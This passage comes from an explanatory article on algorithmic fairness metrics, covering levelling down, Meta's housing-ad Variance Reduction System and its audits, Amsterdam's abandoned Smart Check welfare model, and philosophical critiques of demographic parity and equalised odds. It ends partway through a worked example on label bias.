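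In one set of simulations, a click on the job ad earns the platform 0.2, and the best alternative use of the space earns 0.03 if the user is a man. The platform therefore shows the ad to men whose chance of clicking is above 0.03/0.2, or 15%. If the alternative earns 0.1 when the user is a woman, the threshold for women is 50%. With the simulated click probabilities, about 9% of men and 3% of women would see the ad. Demographic parity would bring both figures to between 5% and 6%, so women would gain and men would lose.

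The result changes as advertisers pay more to reach women. Once the alternative earns 0.353 for a woman, an unconstrained platform would show the job ad to about 9% of men and no women. Under a fairness constraint, Baumann finds that the most profitable solution is to show it to nobody. This closes the gap by removing men's access, and women gain nothing. Meta accepted this kind of parity for housing ads in a US legal settlement, though the simulations do not reproduce Meta's system.

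Baumann then added a second constraint, that the platform must show the job ad as many times as it would without a fairness requirement. This prevented levelling down. Women gained, men still lost, and the platform paid more of the cost. But the platform might pass its costs on to advertisers, and the simulation leaves out the details of real advertising auctions.

Hu and Chen (2020), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, track each group's welfare as the permitted gap between groups shrinks, and find that a stricter constraint can leave both groups worse off. Always preferring the classifier with the smaller gap therefore violates the Pareto principle, which says that an option that is better for everyone is the better option.

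Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) reach a related conclusion about causal definitions of fairness in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and Their Consequences*. Such a definition may require, for example, that a decision would have been the same had the applicant been of another race. They prove that university admissions policies satisfying any of several such definitions are almost always Pareto-dominated: everyone who values both academic preparation and diversity would prefer some other policy. One definition requires the university to admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of qualifications. The alternative policy would be better in the eyes of people judging admissions as a whole, but not necessarily better for every applicant, since someone still has to be rejected.

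### Can levelling down be justified?

When places are scarce, one group's loss may be unavoidable. If a company has ten jobs and usually gives eight to men, it cannot hire more women without hiring fewer men. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such losses can be justified, because the other group's gain depends on them. They think cancer screening is different, since detecting a white patient's cancer takes nothing away from a Black patient. That is true of the prediction, but if follow-up scans run short, giving more to one group means giving fewer to the other.

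Scarcity is a weaker defence of the usual training objective, because that objective rarely includes the number of places. An objective that combines error with a gap between groups can reduce the total number of people selected even when nothing is scarce. Fixing the number of places doesn't always prevent levelling down either. In the earlier admissions example, the university filled all 30 places for women, but predictive parity reduced the expected number of graduates by seven without benefiting any men.

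Some egalitarians think that equality is good in itself. On this view, abolishing public housing improves the world in one respect, because then nobody has it while others go without. Critics reply that a change cannot make things better if it is better for nobody. Most egalitarians are pluralists, who value equality alongside other things such as welfare, so they can say that the loss of housing outweighs the gain in equality. A fairness penalty resembles pluralism, with λ as the weight on equality, except that equality is traded off against prediction error instead of welfare.

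Strict equality has defenders within the field. Mittelstadt and colleagues quote Kuppler and colleagues, who see "no obvious reason" why some people should deserve or need a higher probability of prediction errors than others. This supports objecting to the original gap in the cancer example, but it is a poor reason to miss 11 more cancers, because improving the test for Black patients did not require making it worse for white patients.

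Equality may also matter for people's standing in society. Large inequalities can make those at the bottom servile and those at the top arrogant, and they make it harder for people to live together as equals. But levelling down can damage people's standing too. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them, and the Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. The closure left Black and white residents equally without public pools, but it was clearly not a sign of equal respect.

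Making some people worse off to close a gap can be a way of supporting the disadvantaged group, depending on the motive. During a legal dispute over same-sex marriage, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had settled the matter. Gay and lesbian residents understood this as support, partly because it was temporary and was meant to end with marriage for everyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could do something similar by making a model worse for the majority, so that a company cannot profit from the model until it also works for the minority. This would work only if the company noticed the loss, which could easily be missed in a report that gives only overall accuracy and the gap between groups.

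## What happened when working systems were optimised for a fairness metric?

Most of the evidence so far comes from benchmark datasets and simulations, but outsiders have examined two live systems in unusual detail. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, adjusts who sees housing ads in the United States so that the audience matches a target mix of sexes and races, and it has met its targets. The city of Amsterdam tried to build a model that would pick out welfare applications for investigation without wrongly flagging some groups more than others, but it missed its targets and abandoned the attempt.

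### How Meta balances housing ads

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but Meta's software decides which members of that audience see the ad. In June 2022 the US Department of Justice sued Meta, alleging discrimination by race, sex and other traits in its housing ads, and the two sides settled within a week. According to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta had to pay a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and build its Variance Reduction System.

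"Variance" does not have its usual statistical meaning here. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula as

variance = ½ × Σ_g | eligible ratio_g − delivery ratio_g |

The delivery ratio is group g's share of the ad's impressions (an impression is one showing of an ad to one person). The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ads, from any advertiser, that Meta showed to the chosen audience in the previous 30 days. In their example, men receive 40% of an ad's impressions and women 60%, while the eligible ratio is 50% for each. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men for the two ratios to match.

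This resembles demographic parity, except that the baseline is the share of ads each group has been seeing. If women make up half of an audience but saw 60% of its ads last month, their target is 60%. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer based on the audit by Imana and colleagues, argues that the target should not depend on earlier ad delivery.

Meta changes who sees an ad by changing its bids. When someone opens Facebook, the ads aimed at that person compete in an auction, and each ad's total value is

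bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The action rate is the probability that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose an ad for a flat bids 10 and has a quality score of 0.1, and Meta estimates a 3% chance that a certain woman will click and a 2% chance that a certain man will. The ad is worth 0.40 in her auction and 0.30 in his. If the best rival ad is worth 0.35 in both, only the woman sees the ad for the flat. The Variance Reduction System multiplies the bid, which can close this gap in two ways. Raising the bid by 30% for the man lifts the ad's value to 0.36, so he sees it too. Lowering the bid by 20% for the woman cuts the value to 0.34, so neither of them sees it.

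In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Meta's engineers describe a machine-learning module that decides whether to adjust a bid up or down. They present it as a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. The module receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the ad's variance, but not anyone's sex or race. To measure the variance, Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes.

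The system therefore steers ad delivery towards a metric. This is closer to post-processing with adjusted thresholds, although the system keeps correcting itself while the ad runs. It is not a training penalty, because it adds no fairness term to the models that estimate clicks.

The settlement sets a minimum for coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance stays within 5% or 10%, so some ads can exceed those limits. Guidehouse, a consultancy, checks coverage every four months. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, and the department approved it. The table compares Guidehouse's first review, from 2023, with its fifth, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), for ads with more than 1,000 impressions.

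| Variance within | First target | First result | Final target | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, sex | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| 5%, sex | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| 10%, race | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| 5%, race | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target. Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse calculated them from totals that Meta supplied. Guidehouse also tested Meta's sampling and race estimates on artificial data and found nothing that changed its verdict.

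### What the targets leave out

Imana and colleagues point out three ways to meet the targets without giving more people access to housing ads. The first is to show the same people the same ad repeatedly. If Meta showed an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex would receive half the impressions, and if the eligible audience were also split equally, the variance would be zero. Imana and colleagues recommend counting the people an ad reaches instead of its impressions.

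Meta could also exempt its largest ads. An ad with a million impressions counts the same towards coverage as one with a thousand, and the target for race lets 19% of ads exceed the 10% limit. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect from about 33,000 US political ads with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The largest 19% of these ads received 78.9% of the impressions. Under the 5% limit, which 39% of ads may exceed, exempting the largest ads could exclude 90.3% of impressions from the system. The settlement permits this, but there is no evidence that Meta has exempted ads this way. Impressions may also be less concentrated among housing ads than among political ads, though Imana and colleagues say that data published by Meta support the comparison.

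The targets also allow the total number of impressions to fall. Lowering the woman's bid in the auction example would count as much toward them as raising the man's. Baumann's simulations of job ads had already shown that a platform might choose to level down in this way.

### A test with real ads

Imana and colleagues tested the system in practice by buying pairs of ads that were identical except that one was labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Real housing ads would not have worked, because Meta requires advertisers to label them. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and targeted 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Six ads, three audiences and two traits (race and sex) made 36 pairs.

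Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad. Imana and colleagues therefore selected only Black voters from some parts of the state and only white voters from others, so that they could infer a viewer's race from location.

The system did what the settlement required. In all 18 pairs used to test race, racial variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them it fell below 5%. Variance by sex needed less correction, since it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the system.

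These figures depend on the eligible ratio, which outsiders cannot see. Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that ran with the system on. This is partly circular, since any consistent result would look like success. But their estimate of 42% Black and 58% white is close to the 43% and 57% among people Meta matched to accounts.

The system improved balance, but on average it reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.82% and raised the advertiser's cost per person reached by 12.02%. These two figures largely reflect the same effect, because both versions of an ad had the same budget.

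Imana and colleagues looked more closely at the hair product, whose ad Meta would have shown disproportionately to Black women without the system. In four of its six pairs, both groups saw less of the ad when the system was on, so the gap closed by levelling down. In a fifth, one group saw much less of the ad and the other did not see correspondingly more. But six pairs is a small sample, and the two ads in each pair went to different audiences so that they would not bid against each other. Some of the differences may come from other advertisers' bids that day. The average over all 36 pairs is better evidence that reach fell.

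Meta has also extended the system voluntarily. Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, announced that it covered US job and credit ads from October 2023. Imana and colleagues ran the hair ad again under those labels:

| Label on the hair ad | Share of impressions going to Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

Variance stayed above 10% for the job and credit labels. This was one ad with three audiences, but it suggests the system does much less where no court has set a target.

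### Splitting the budget instead

Imana and colleagues then tried a simpler method. They divided the $20 into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined results with those of one $20 campaign under Meta's system. In another 36 comparisons, the divided budget nearly always reached more Black people, white people, men and women, at a lower cost per person. Balance therefore does not require the extra cost of Meta's system.

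Equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences, since one group may cost more to reach than another. Landlords also could not use this method directly, because Meta bars housing advertisers from targeting by sex and few of them know the race of the people they want to reach. Meta would have to split the budget for them, using the estimates it already makes. Including more traits would also multiply the number of separate campaigns. Imana and colleagues present the method as a starting point for better designs.

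An outside audit can't settle everything. Imana and colleagues saw neither the bids nor the multipliers, so they could measure the rise in costs but not trace how it happened. Meta also adds random noise to its counts by race to protect privacy, and it could attribute a discrepancy found by an auditor to this noise. Guidehouse has better access to Meta's reports, but it runs no test ads and receives no data on costs, so its reviews could not have revealed the fall in reach.

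The Justice Department announced the targets in January 2023, in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, and said that court oversight would run until 27 June 2026. Its case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviews by Guidehouse but no plan for after the oversight ends.

### Amsterdam's choice of metric

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether the application needs investigating. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and in more than half of cases they find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors among those it investigated, and treat groups more equally than caseworkers had.

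Amsterdam gave its code and documents to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, and ran the journalists' tests on records it could not legally share. The results appear in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Lighthouse Reports wrote the second with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, and the Pulitzer Center republished it.

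Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not sex, nationality or age, and it flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56. A positive prediction is the unfavourable one here, as it was with COMPAS. The first version gave these results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
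| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of sound applications flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and on Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency.

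Equalising the false positive share across groups can still leave people with sound applications more likely to be flagged in one group than in another. Dividing the share by the false positive rate in the table gives the proportion of applications that were sound, which was 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had equalised the share at 15%, a Dutch applicant with a sound application would have had a 28% chance of being flagged, compared with 37% for a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application.

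### Reweighting the training data

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, had wrongly flagged more women and more Dutch nationals.

To correct the bias by nationality, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had been worth investigating and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the other two combinations. For example, suppose the records contain 100 people from each group, and investigators judged 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western applicants worth investigating. The weights could then be:

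| | Worth investigating | Weight | Not worth investigating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 40 | 1.25 | 60 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western | 60 | 0.83 | 40 | 1.25 |

Every cell now counts as 50 people. In the weighted data, nationality does not predict whether someone was worth investigating, so features that stand in for nationality are less useful to the model.

Reweighting is related to adding a fairness term to the objective. The reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues also weights training examples, but it keeps revising the weights until the gap is small enough. When the weights are fixed in advance, as in the example, training minimises ordinary weighted error, and the objective does not include the gap. The weights in the table also push towards equal flagging rates, while the city wanted equal false positive shares. Smart Check is therefore evidence about the wider practice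 of adjusting a model until it meets a metric, and only indirect evidence about penalties and constraints.

The retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, but Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates had grown, as expected when groups' base rates differ. The model had also become less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that balancing the model by nationality would not specifically protect groups such as migrant women.

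### The live pilot

The city stated in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did. It then used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications between spring and summer 2023. Employees checked each flagged case before opening a full investigation.

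Neither statement turned out to be true. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed: women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the excess of flags could easily have been fixed. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the city's welfare population, so the scores were too high and the threshold of 0.56 too low. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though part of it may be chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 16.5% of 800 women and 13.5% of 800 men, the gap would be 3 percentage points, or 22% in relative terms, with a standard error of 1.8 points. An unbiased model would produce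 a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about one time in ten. The applicants may also have differed from those of 2021, and the labels were unreliable, since the city admitted that deciding who was "investigation-worthy" involved subjective judgement.

The team wanted about another year to test and refine the model. But Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not rule out that the model was discriminating, and real applicants were now bearing the consequences. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimates that it spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

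In March 2022, before any of these results, an advisory council that includes welfare recipients had asked the city to stop. It argued that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and better weights would not have resolved that objection for its members.

Amsterdam has gone back to using caseworkers, though its own analysis had found that their decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that going back was also a decision, and that many of the criticisms of the model apply equally to the caseworkers. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

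## Does an equal number mean a fair outcome?

With another year's work, Amsterdam might have closed the gaps it was measuring. Some critics would still have objected, because they doubt that closing such a gap makes decisions fair. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, base their objection on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They argue that anyone who optimises for a fairness metric is assuming that fairness is an exception to this law.

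They think fairness metrics are especially vulnerable, because each one reduces a complicated moral idea to a single number. A company could bring a gap in hiring rates to zero by correcting appraisals that undervalue women, training more women, or hiring women at random. If nobody is trying to reduce the gap, a small one is at least some evidence that the company treats applicants well. A training procedure that minimises the gap will favour whichever change reduces accuracy least, so a small gap is then much weaker evidence.

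### Where a difference comes from

Weerts and colleagues argue that one cannot tell whether a gap is unfair without knowing what caused it. They build on Hertweck and colleagues' four-stage framework, which runs from a person's innate potential to the model's decision, and add a fifth stage for utility, which is how much the decision helps or harms the person. Differences between groups can arise at each stage.

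| Stage | Example in hiring | What can make groups differ at the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Potential | Capacity to learn the job | Life's bias, such as unequal schooling |
| Actual qualities | Knowledge of the job | Measurement bias, such as managers who underrate women |
| Measurements | Years of experience, appraisal scores | Technical bias, such as a model that is less accurate for women |
| Decisions | Who gets an interview | Unequal utility, as when an interview matters more to the unemployed |
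| Utility | How much the interview helps the applicant | |

An employer may see that women have lower appraisal scores, but it cannot tell from the scores alone whether women had less training or managers marked them down. The two causes give applicants different moral claims. On a formal view of equality, employers should treat equally qualified people alike, so they must correct for biased managers but not for unequal schooling. On a substantive view, people should also have had a fair chance to become qualified. Luck egalitarians, for example, accept inequalities that come from informed choices but not those that come from luck, such as being born into a poor family.

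Weerts and colleagues use the framework to work out when two metrics are justified. Demographic parity can be justified if the groups have equal potential, unjust circumstances have left one less qualified, and everyone selected benefits. It can also be justified if the groups are equally qualified but biased measurements hide this. Error rates are unreliable in that case because they are calculated by checking decisions against the same biased measurements. Equalised odds can be justified if the measurements are sound and the base rates equal, but the model is less accurate for one group. If the same decision helps one group more than another, neither metric is right in general.

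### Treating the wrong patients

In one example, a model predicts who will get a deadly disease, and doctors give the people it identifies a preventive treatment with severe side effects. Everyone is born with the same risk, but many members of group A live in areas without affordable, nutritious food, so more of them become ill. A luck egalitarian would call this difference unjust, which seems to support demographic parity.

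Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 120 in A and 60 in B will get the disease, and the model predicts perfectly. Without a fairness constraint, doctors treat exactly those 180 people. Under demographic parity, they must treat the same number in each group:

| People treated in each group | People in A who miss treatment they need | People in B treated needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 0 |
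| 90 | 30 | 30 |
| 120 | 0 | 60 |

Each of these options harms someone and helps nobody. In the first row, everyone harmed belongs to the group that already suffered from poor food, and in the second row, half of those harmed do. Parity fails here because treatment benefits only people who would become ill, whereas an interview benefits any qualified applicant.

Few people would choose demographic parity for a medical test. A perfect model satisfies equalised odds, but equalised odds is not the same as equal benefit either. Suppose a missed case and a needless treatment do equal harm. A model whose only mistakes are ten missed cases in one group and ten needless treatments in the other then harms both groups equally, but it violates equalised odds.

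Weerts and colleagues also describe a version in which the gap reveals a real problem but closing it does harm. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people in each group have the disease, but those in A more often lack symptoms. The best available test finds 80 cases in B and only 50 in A, with no false alarms. The treatment rates are therefore 8% in B and 5% in A, and 30 more ill people go untreated in A than in B. To equalise the rates, doctors would have to treat another 30 people from A without knowing which of them were ill. Only 50 of the remaining 950 people in A have the disease, so if the 30 were chosen at random, about 28 would not have it. The gap would then be zero, but doctors would still miss nearly half the cases in A, and the metric would no longer show that they needed a better test.

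### When parity corrects a mistake

In the hiring example, equalising selection rates can correct an injustice. A company invites applicants to interview if a model predicts that they would get high appraisal scores. The model learned from past scores, and managers had given women lower scores than equally good men. If the managers took about five points off every woman's score, a threshold of 70 for everyone would require women to be as good as men who score 75. Lowering the threshold to 65 for women would hold both groups to the same standard, and would also equalise their selection rates if men and women are equally good.

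The correction works because the bias affects all women about equally and the company knows how large it is. It would fail in the earlier example, where ratings were too low only for mothers. The usual training objective rewards agreement with the managers' scores, bias included, and a small gap between groups. It contains no information about the size of the bias or whom it affects. Weerts and colleagues also point out that equal interview rates come too late to make up for poor schooling and do not guarantee fair treatment in the rest of the hiring process.

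### One threshold, different error rates

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) object to comparing error rates even when nobody optimises for them. They argue that a difference in error rates reflects how risk is spread within each group more than how well a decision-maker treats people.

Suppose a court detains every defendant whose risk of reoffending is above 50%, and its risk estimates are exactly right. Each group has 100 defendants, of whom 40 would reoffend if released.

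| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 50 people at 60%, 50 at 20% | 20 people at 80%, 80 at 30% |
| Detained | 50 | 20 |
| Detained, but would not have reoffended | 20 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 7% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 40% |
| Precision | 60% | 80% |

The court applies the same threshold to everyone, yet among defendants who would not reoffend, those in group A are five times as likely to be detained. This happens because group A has more people just above the threshold, and many of them would not have reoffended. The conflict that Chouldechova identified does not explain the difference, because the base rates are equal.

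Economists and statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality. Whether the court applies one standard depends on how it treats people at the margin, close to the threshold. Error rates also count everyone further from the threshold, so they change with the mix of people in each group.

The court could equalise the false positive rates by changing its decisions about only one group. It could release 40 of the 50 people it detains in A, although each is more likely than not to reoffend, or detain about 23 people in B whose risk is only 30%. It could also eliminate false positives in A by ignoring the information that distinguishes the group's members. All 100 would then have an estimated risk of 40%, and the court would detain none of them.

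Corbett-Davies and Goel tried something similar with the COMPAS records from Broward County. They trained a model to predict arrests for violent crime. Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate than white defendants, even though the model ranked them by risk slightly more accurately, with an AUC of 0.76 compared with 0.75. They then made the scores for Black defendants less informative by giving high-risk and low-risk people the same average score. The two groups' false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. This weakens Hardt and colleagues' argument that requiring equal error rates would encourage developers to collect better data on the group with more errors, because a developer could also meet the requirement by making predictions worse.

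### A medical test with no shortage

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues discuss diabetes screening in the 2023 journal version of the paper. Tests are plentiful, so screening one person doesn't prevent anyone else from being screened. The researchers used a national health survey to estimate diabetes risk for about 15,000 US adults. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of White Americans had diabetes. The table compares a single threshold, which other researchers had recommended on medical grounds, with the two thresholds that demographic parity would require.

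| | Asian Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Screened, with a 1.5% threshold for everyone | 81% | 69% |
| False positive rate at that threshold | 79% | 67% |
| Threshold needed for demographic parity | 2.2% | 1% |
| Screened under demographic parity | 75% | 75% |

Under parity, some Asian Americans with a risk of 2% would miss a test that is worth having, and some White Americans with a risk of 1.2% would have one that is not. The best threshold for a patient is

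t = cost of the test / benefit of early treatment

where the cost includes discomfort and lost time. A threshold of 1.5% implies that early treatment is worth about 67 times what the test costs. The thresholds for parity imply that it is worth 45 times the cost for an Asian American and 100 times for a White American, which nobody believes. Weerts and colleagues make a similar point about equalised odds. When base rates differ, equalising error rates implies that the same mistake matters more in one group than in another, and developers should be able to say why.

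Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that for almost every combination of risk distributions, the policy with the greatest benefit violates both demographic parity and equality of false positive rates. But the theorem concerns exact equality, which would rarely occur by accident, and developers often tolerate a small gap, so the 12-point gaps in the diabetes data are better evidence that the conflict matters in practice.

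The case for a single threshold depends on accurate risk estimates, which biased labels can undermine, and on mistakes doing about the same harm to everyone. It also depends on who benefits from the threshold. In diabetes screening, the patient gets most of the benefits and burdens. But a bank sets its lending threshold to maximise its own profit, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that this may not be the best threshold for society. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, goes further, arguing that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests because they treat bias as a departure from maximum profit. He would rather study how automated decisions change people's welfare, between and within groups.

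### What people say about individual decisions

Fairness metrics compare groups, but a person refused a loan may object to something other than a difference between groups. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, studied how people in the UK judge automated decisions. Participants read about fictional people whom a computer had turned down for a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, removed from an overbooked flight, or locked out of a bank account.

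In the first study, 19 people each considered 15 cases and thought aloud. Most cases came with one of four kinds of explanation:

- how much each fact counted for or against the person
- how the facts would have to change for a different result
- a similar case from the past
- statistics about people of the same age, sex, income or occupation

Participants rated whether they understood the decision, whether it used appropriate facts, and whether the process and the result were fair.

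Several participants disliked judging someone by comparison with other people. One said the computer was "reducing a human being to a percentage". Others complained that nobody could negotiate with it, or that it had left out relevant facts, such as why someone had failed to repay a loan. They were more willing to accept a refusal if the applicant could have done something differently, and one participant dismissed the group statistics because they gave the person nothing to act on. But another thought it reasonable to charge young men more for insurance, since they have more accidents.

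Binns and colleagues then ran two online studies. In one, each of 325 people saw only one kind of explanation, or none, and the kind of explanation affected their ratings much less than the details of the case did. In the other, 65 people saw all four kinds for the same applicant, and the kind of explanation mattered more. They concluded that there may be no single best way to explain such decisions.

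A group metric measures none of the things these participants complained about. A bank could equalise its error rates and still ignore an applicant's circumstances or give no useful reason for a refusal. We cannot tell from these studies whether people would also object to unequal error rates, because participants judged one person's case at a time and did not see how many mistakes the computer made in each group.

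### The case for equal error rates

A defendant in group A who would not have reoffended might not accept that a single threshold made the court's decision fair. Such defendants have a 33% chance of detention, compared with 7% for those in group B, because they resemble people who do reoffend. If past injustice is the reason many people in A are at high risk, it also harms those who would not reoffend. Weerts and colleagues argue that members of a group that has suffered injustice may have reason to reject a model that reproduces it, and that equalised odds could then be a justified measure of fairness. They attribute a similar argument about pretrial decisions to the philosopher Clinton Castro.

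Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, gives different grounds for comparing error rates between groups. She argues that calibration and predictive parity concern what a judge should believe about a defendant with a given score, while fairness usually concerns what the judge should do. The kinds of mistakes the tool makes matter to that decision, so she compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group.

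In the court example, the total number of mistakes is almost the same in both groups, 30 in A and 28 in B. But in group A the court needlessly detains 20 people and releases 10 who reoffend, while in group B it needlessly detains 4 and releases 24 who reoffend. ProPublica found a similar pattern in COMPAS, which made mistakes about Black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but more often wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk.

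Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool is compounding an earlier injustice, not as unfair in themselves. In the invented example, it would be wrong to suspect biased data, because the risk estimates are exactly right. Her preferred remedy is to make the tool more accurate, for instance by letting it learn that unstable housing predicts reoffending among white defendants but not among Black defendants. Her argument therefore supports measuring the ratios, but gives little support to a penalty that forces them to be equal.

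Castro is more critical in the later *Just Machines*, where he argues that neither equal false positive rates nor calibration is necessary or sufficient for fairness. In his view, such measures capture only whether rules are applied impartially, and an impartially applied rule can still be unfair. He imagines a school district that hires teachers from the colleges whose graduates have raised pupils' test scores the most. Teachers from minorities more often work in poorly funded schools, where scores are harder to raise, and few of them attended the favoured colleges. The district could apply its rule identically to every applicant and still treat minority applicants unfairly. A single threshold has the same problem, since a court or bank can apply it impartially to scores that reflect unequal circumstances.

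### Measuring a gap without aiming at it

Even a flawed metric can reveal discrimination that a single threshold hides. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants, so it scores everyone only by neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, and the bank can apply one threshold to every applicant. But it rejects many Black applicants who would repay, because they live in neighbourhoods with high default rates. A gap in true positive rates between Black and white applicants could expose the problem. A difference in how risk is spread could produce a similar gap without any discrimination, so someone would still have to look at how the bank calculates its scores.

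Developers can measure such gaps only for traits they have on record. *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, December 2025) describes a team that builds a system to rank job applicants and takes care to avoid bias by gender and nationality. The team does not know whether the system disadvantages people of a particular religion or political opinion, because it did not ask applicants about either. Regoli and colleagues leave open whether developers should collect such sensitive information solely to check for discrimination.

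Checking one trait at a time can also miss large differences. Suppose 50 people from each of four groups apply for a job:

| | Men hired | Women hired | Total hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 40 of 100 |
| White applicants | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 40 of 100 |
| Total | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 80 of 200 |

The employer hires 40% of men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, but only 20% of Black women. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no traits define 1,024 groups, many of them too small for reliable statistics. Even a single trait can require a judgement, such as where one age group ends and the next begins.

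Regoli and colleagues, most of whom work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, argue that demanding fair algorithms is nearly meaningless until society settles such questions. They also warn of "fairwashing", in which a company picks a convenient method to make its system look ethical. Weerts and colleagues question whether developers have the moral authority to make these choices, and ask them to be open about the moral reasoning behind their designs.

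## Is accuracy really the price of fairness, and who sets it?

Developers make a moral choice when they set the fairness weight, and to make it they need to know how much accuracy they would lose by narrowing the gap between groups.

A fairness constraint can never raise the best achievable accuracy on the training data. Suppose a bank searches all available models for the one that makes the fewest mistakes on its records. If it then rules out every model with a large gap between groups, the best remaining model was already in the first search, so it cannot be more accurate than the bank's first choice. It can only be equally accurate, which happens when the most accurate model already meets the constraint. On new data, a constraint sometimes improves accuracy by reducing overfitting, but it still cannot improve on the best possible model for that data.

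This argument depends on the records being correct. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known case where the records were misleading. A US healthcare algorithm used patients' past costs as a proxy for their medical needs. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker on average at the same risk score. This is label bias, where the recorded outcome differs from the one that matters, and differs more for one group.

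### When the records are wrong

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and the groups are equally qualified. The employer's records are right for group A, but managers marked a third of the qualified people in group B as unqualified.

| Test result | Applicants per group | Truly qualified, per group | Recorded as qualified, A | Recorded as qualified, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
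| Strong | 30 | 27 | 27 | 18 |
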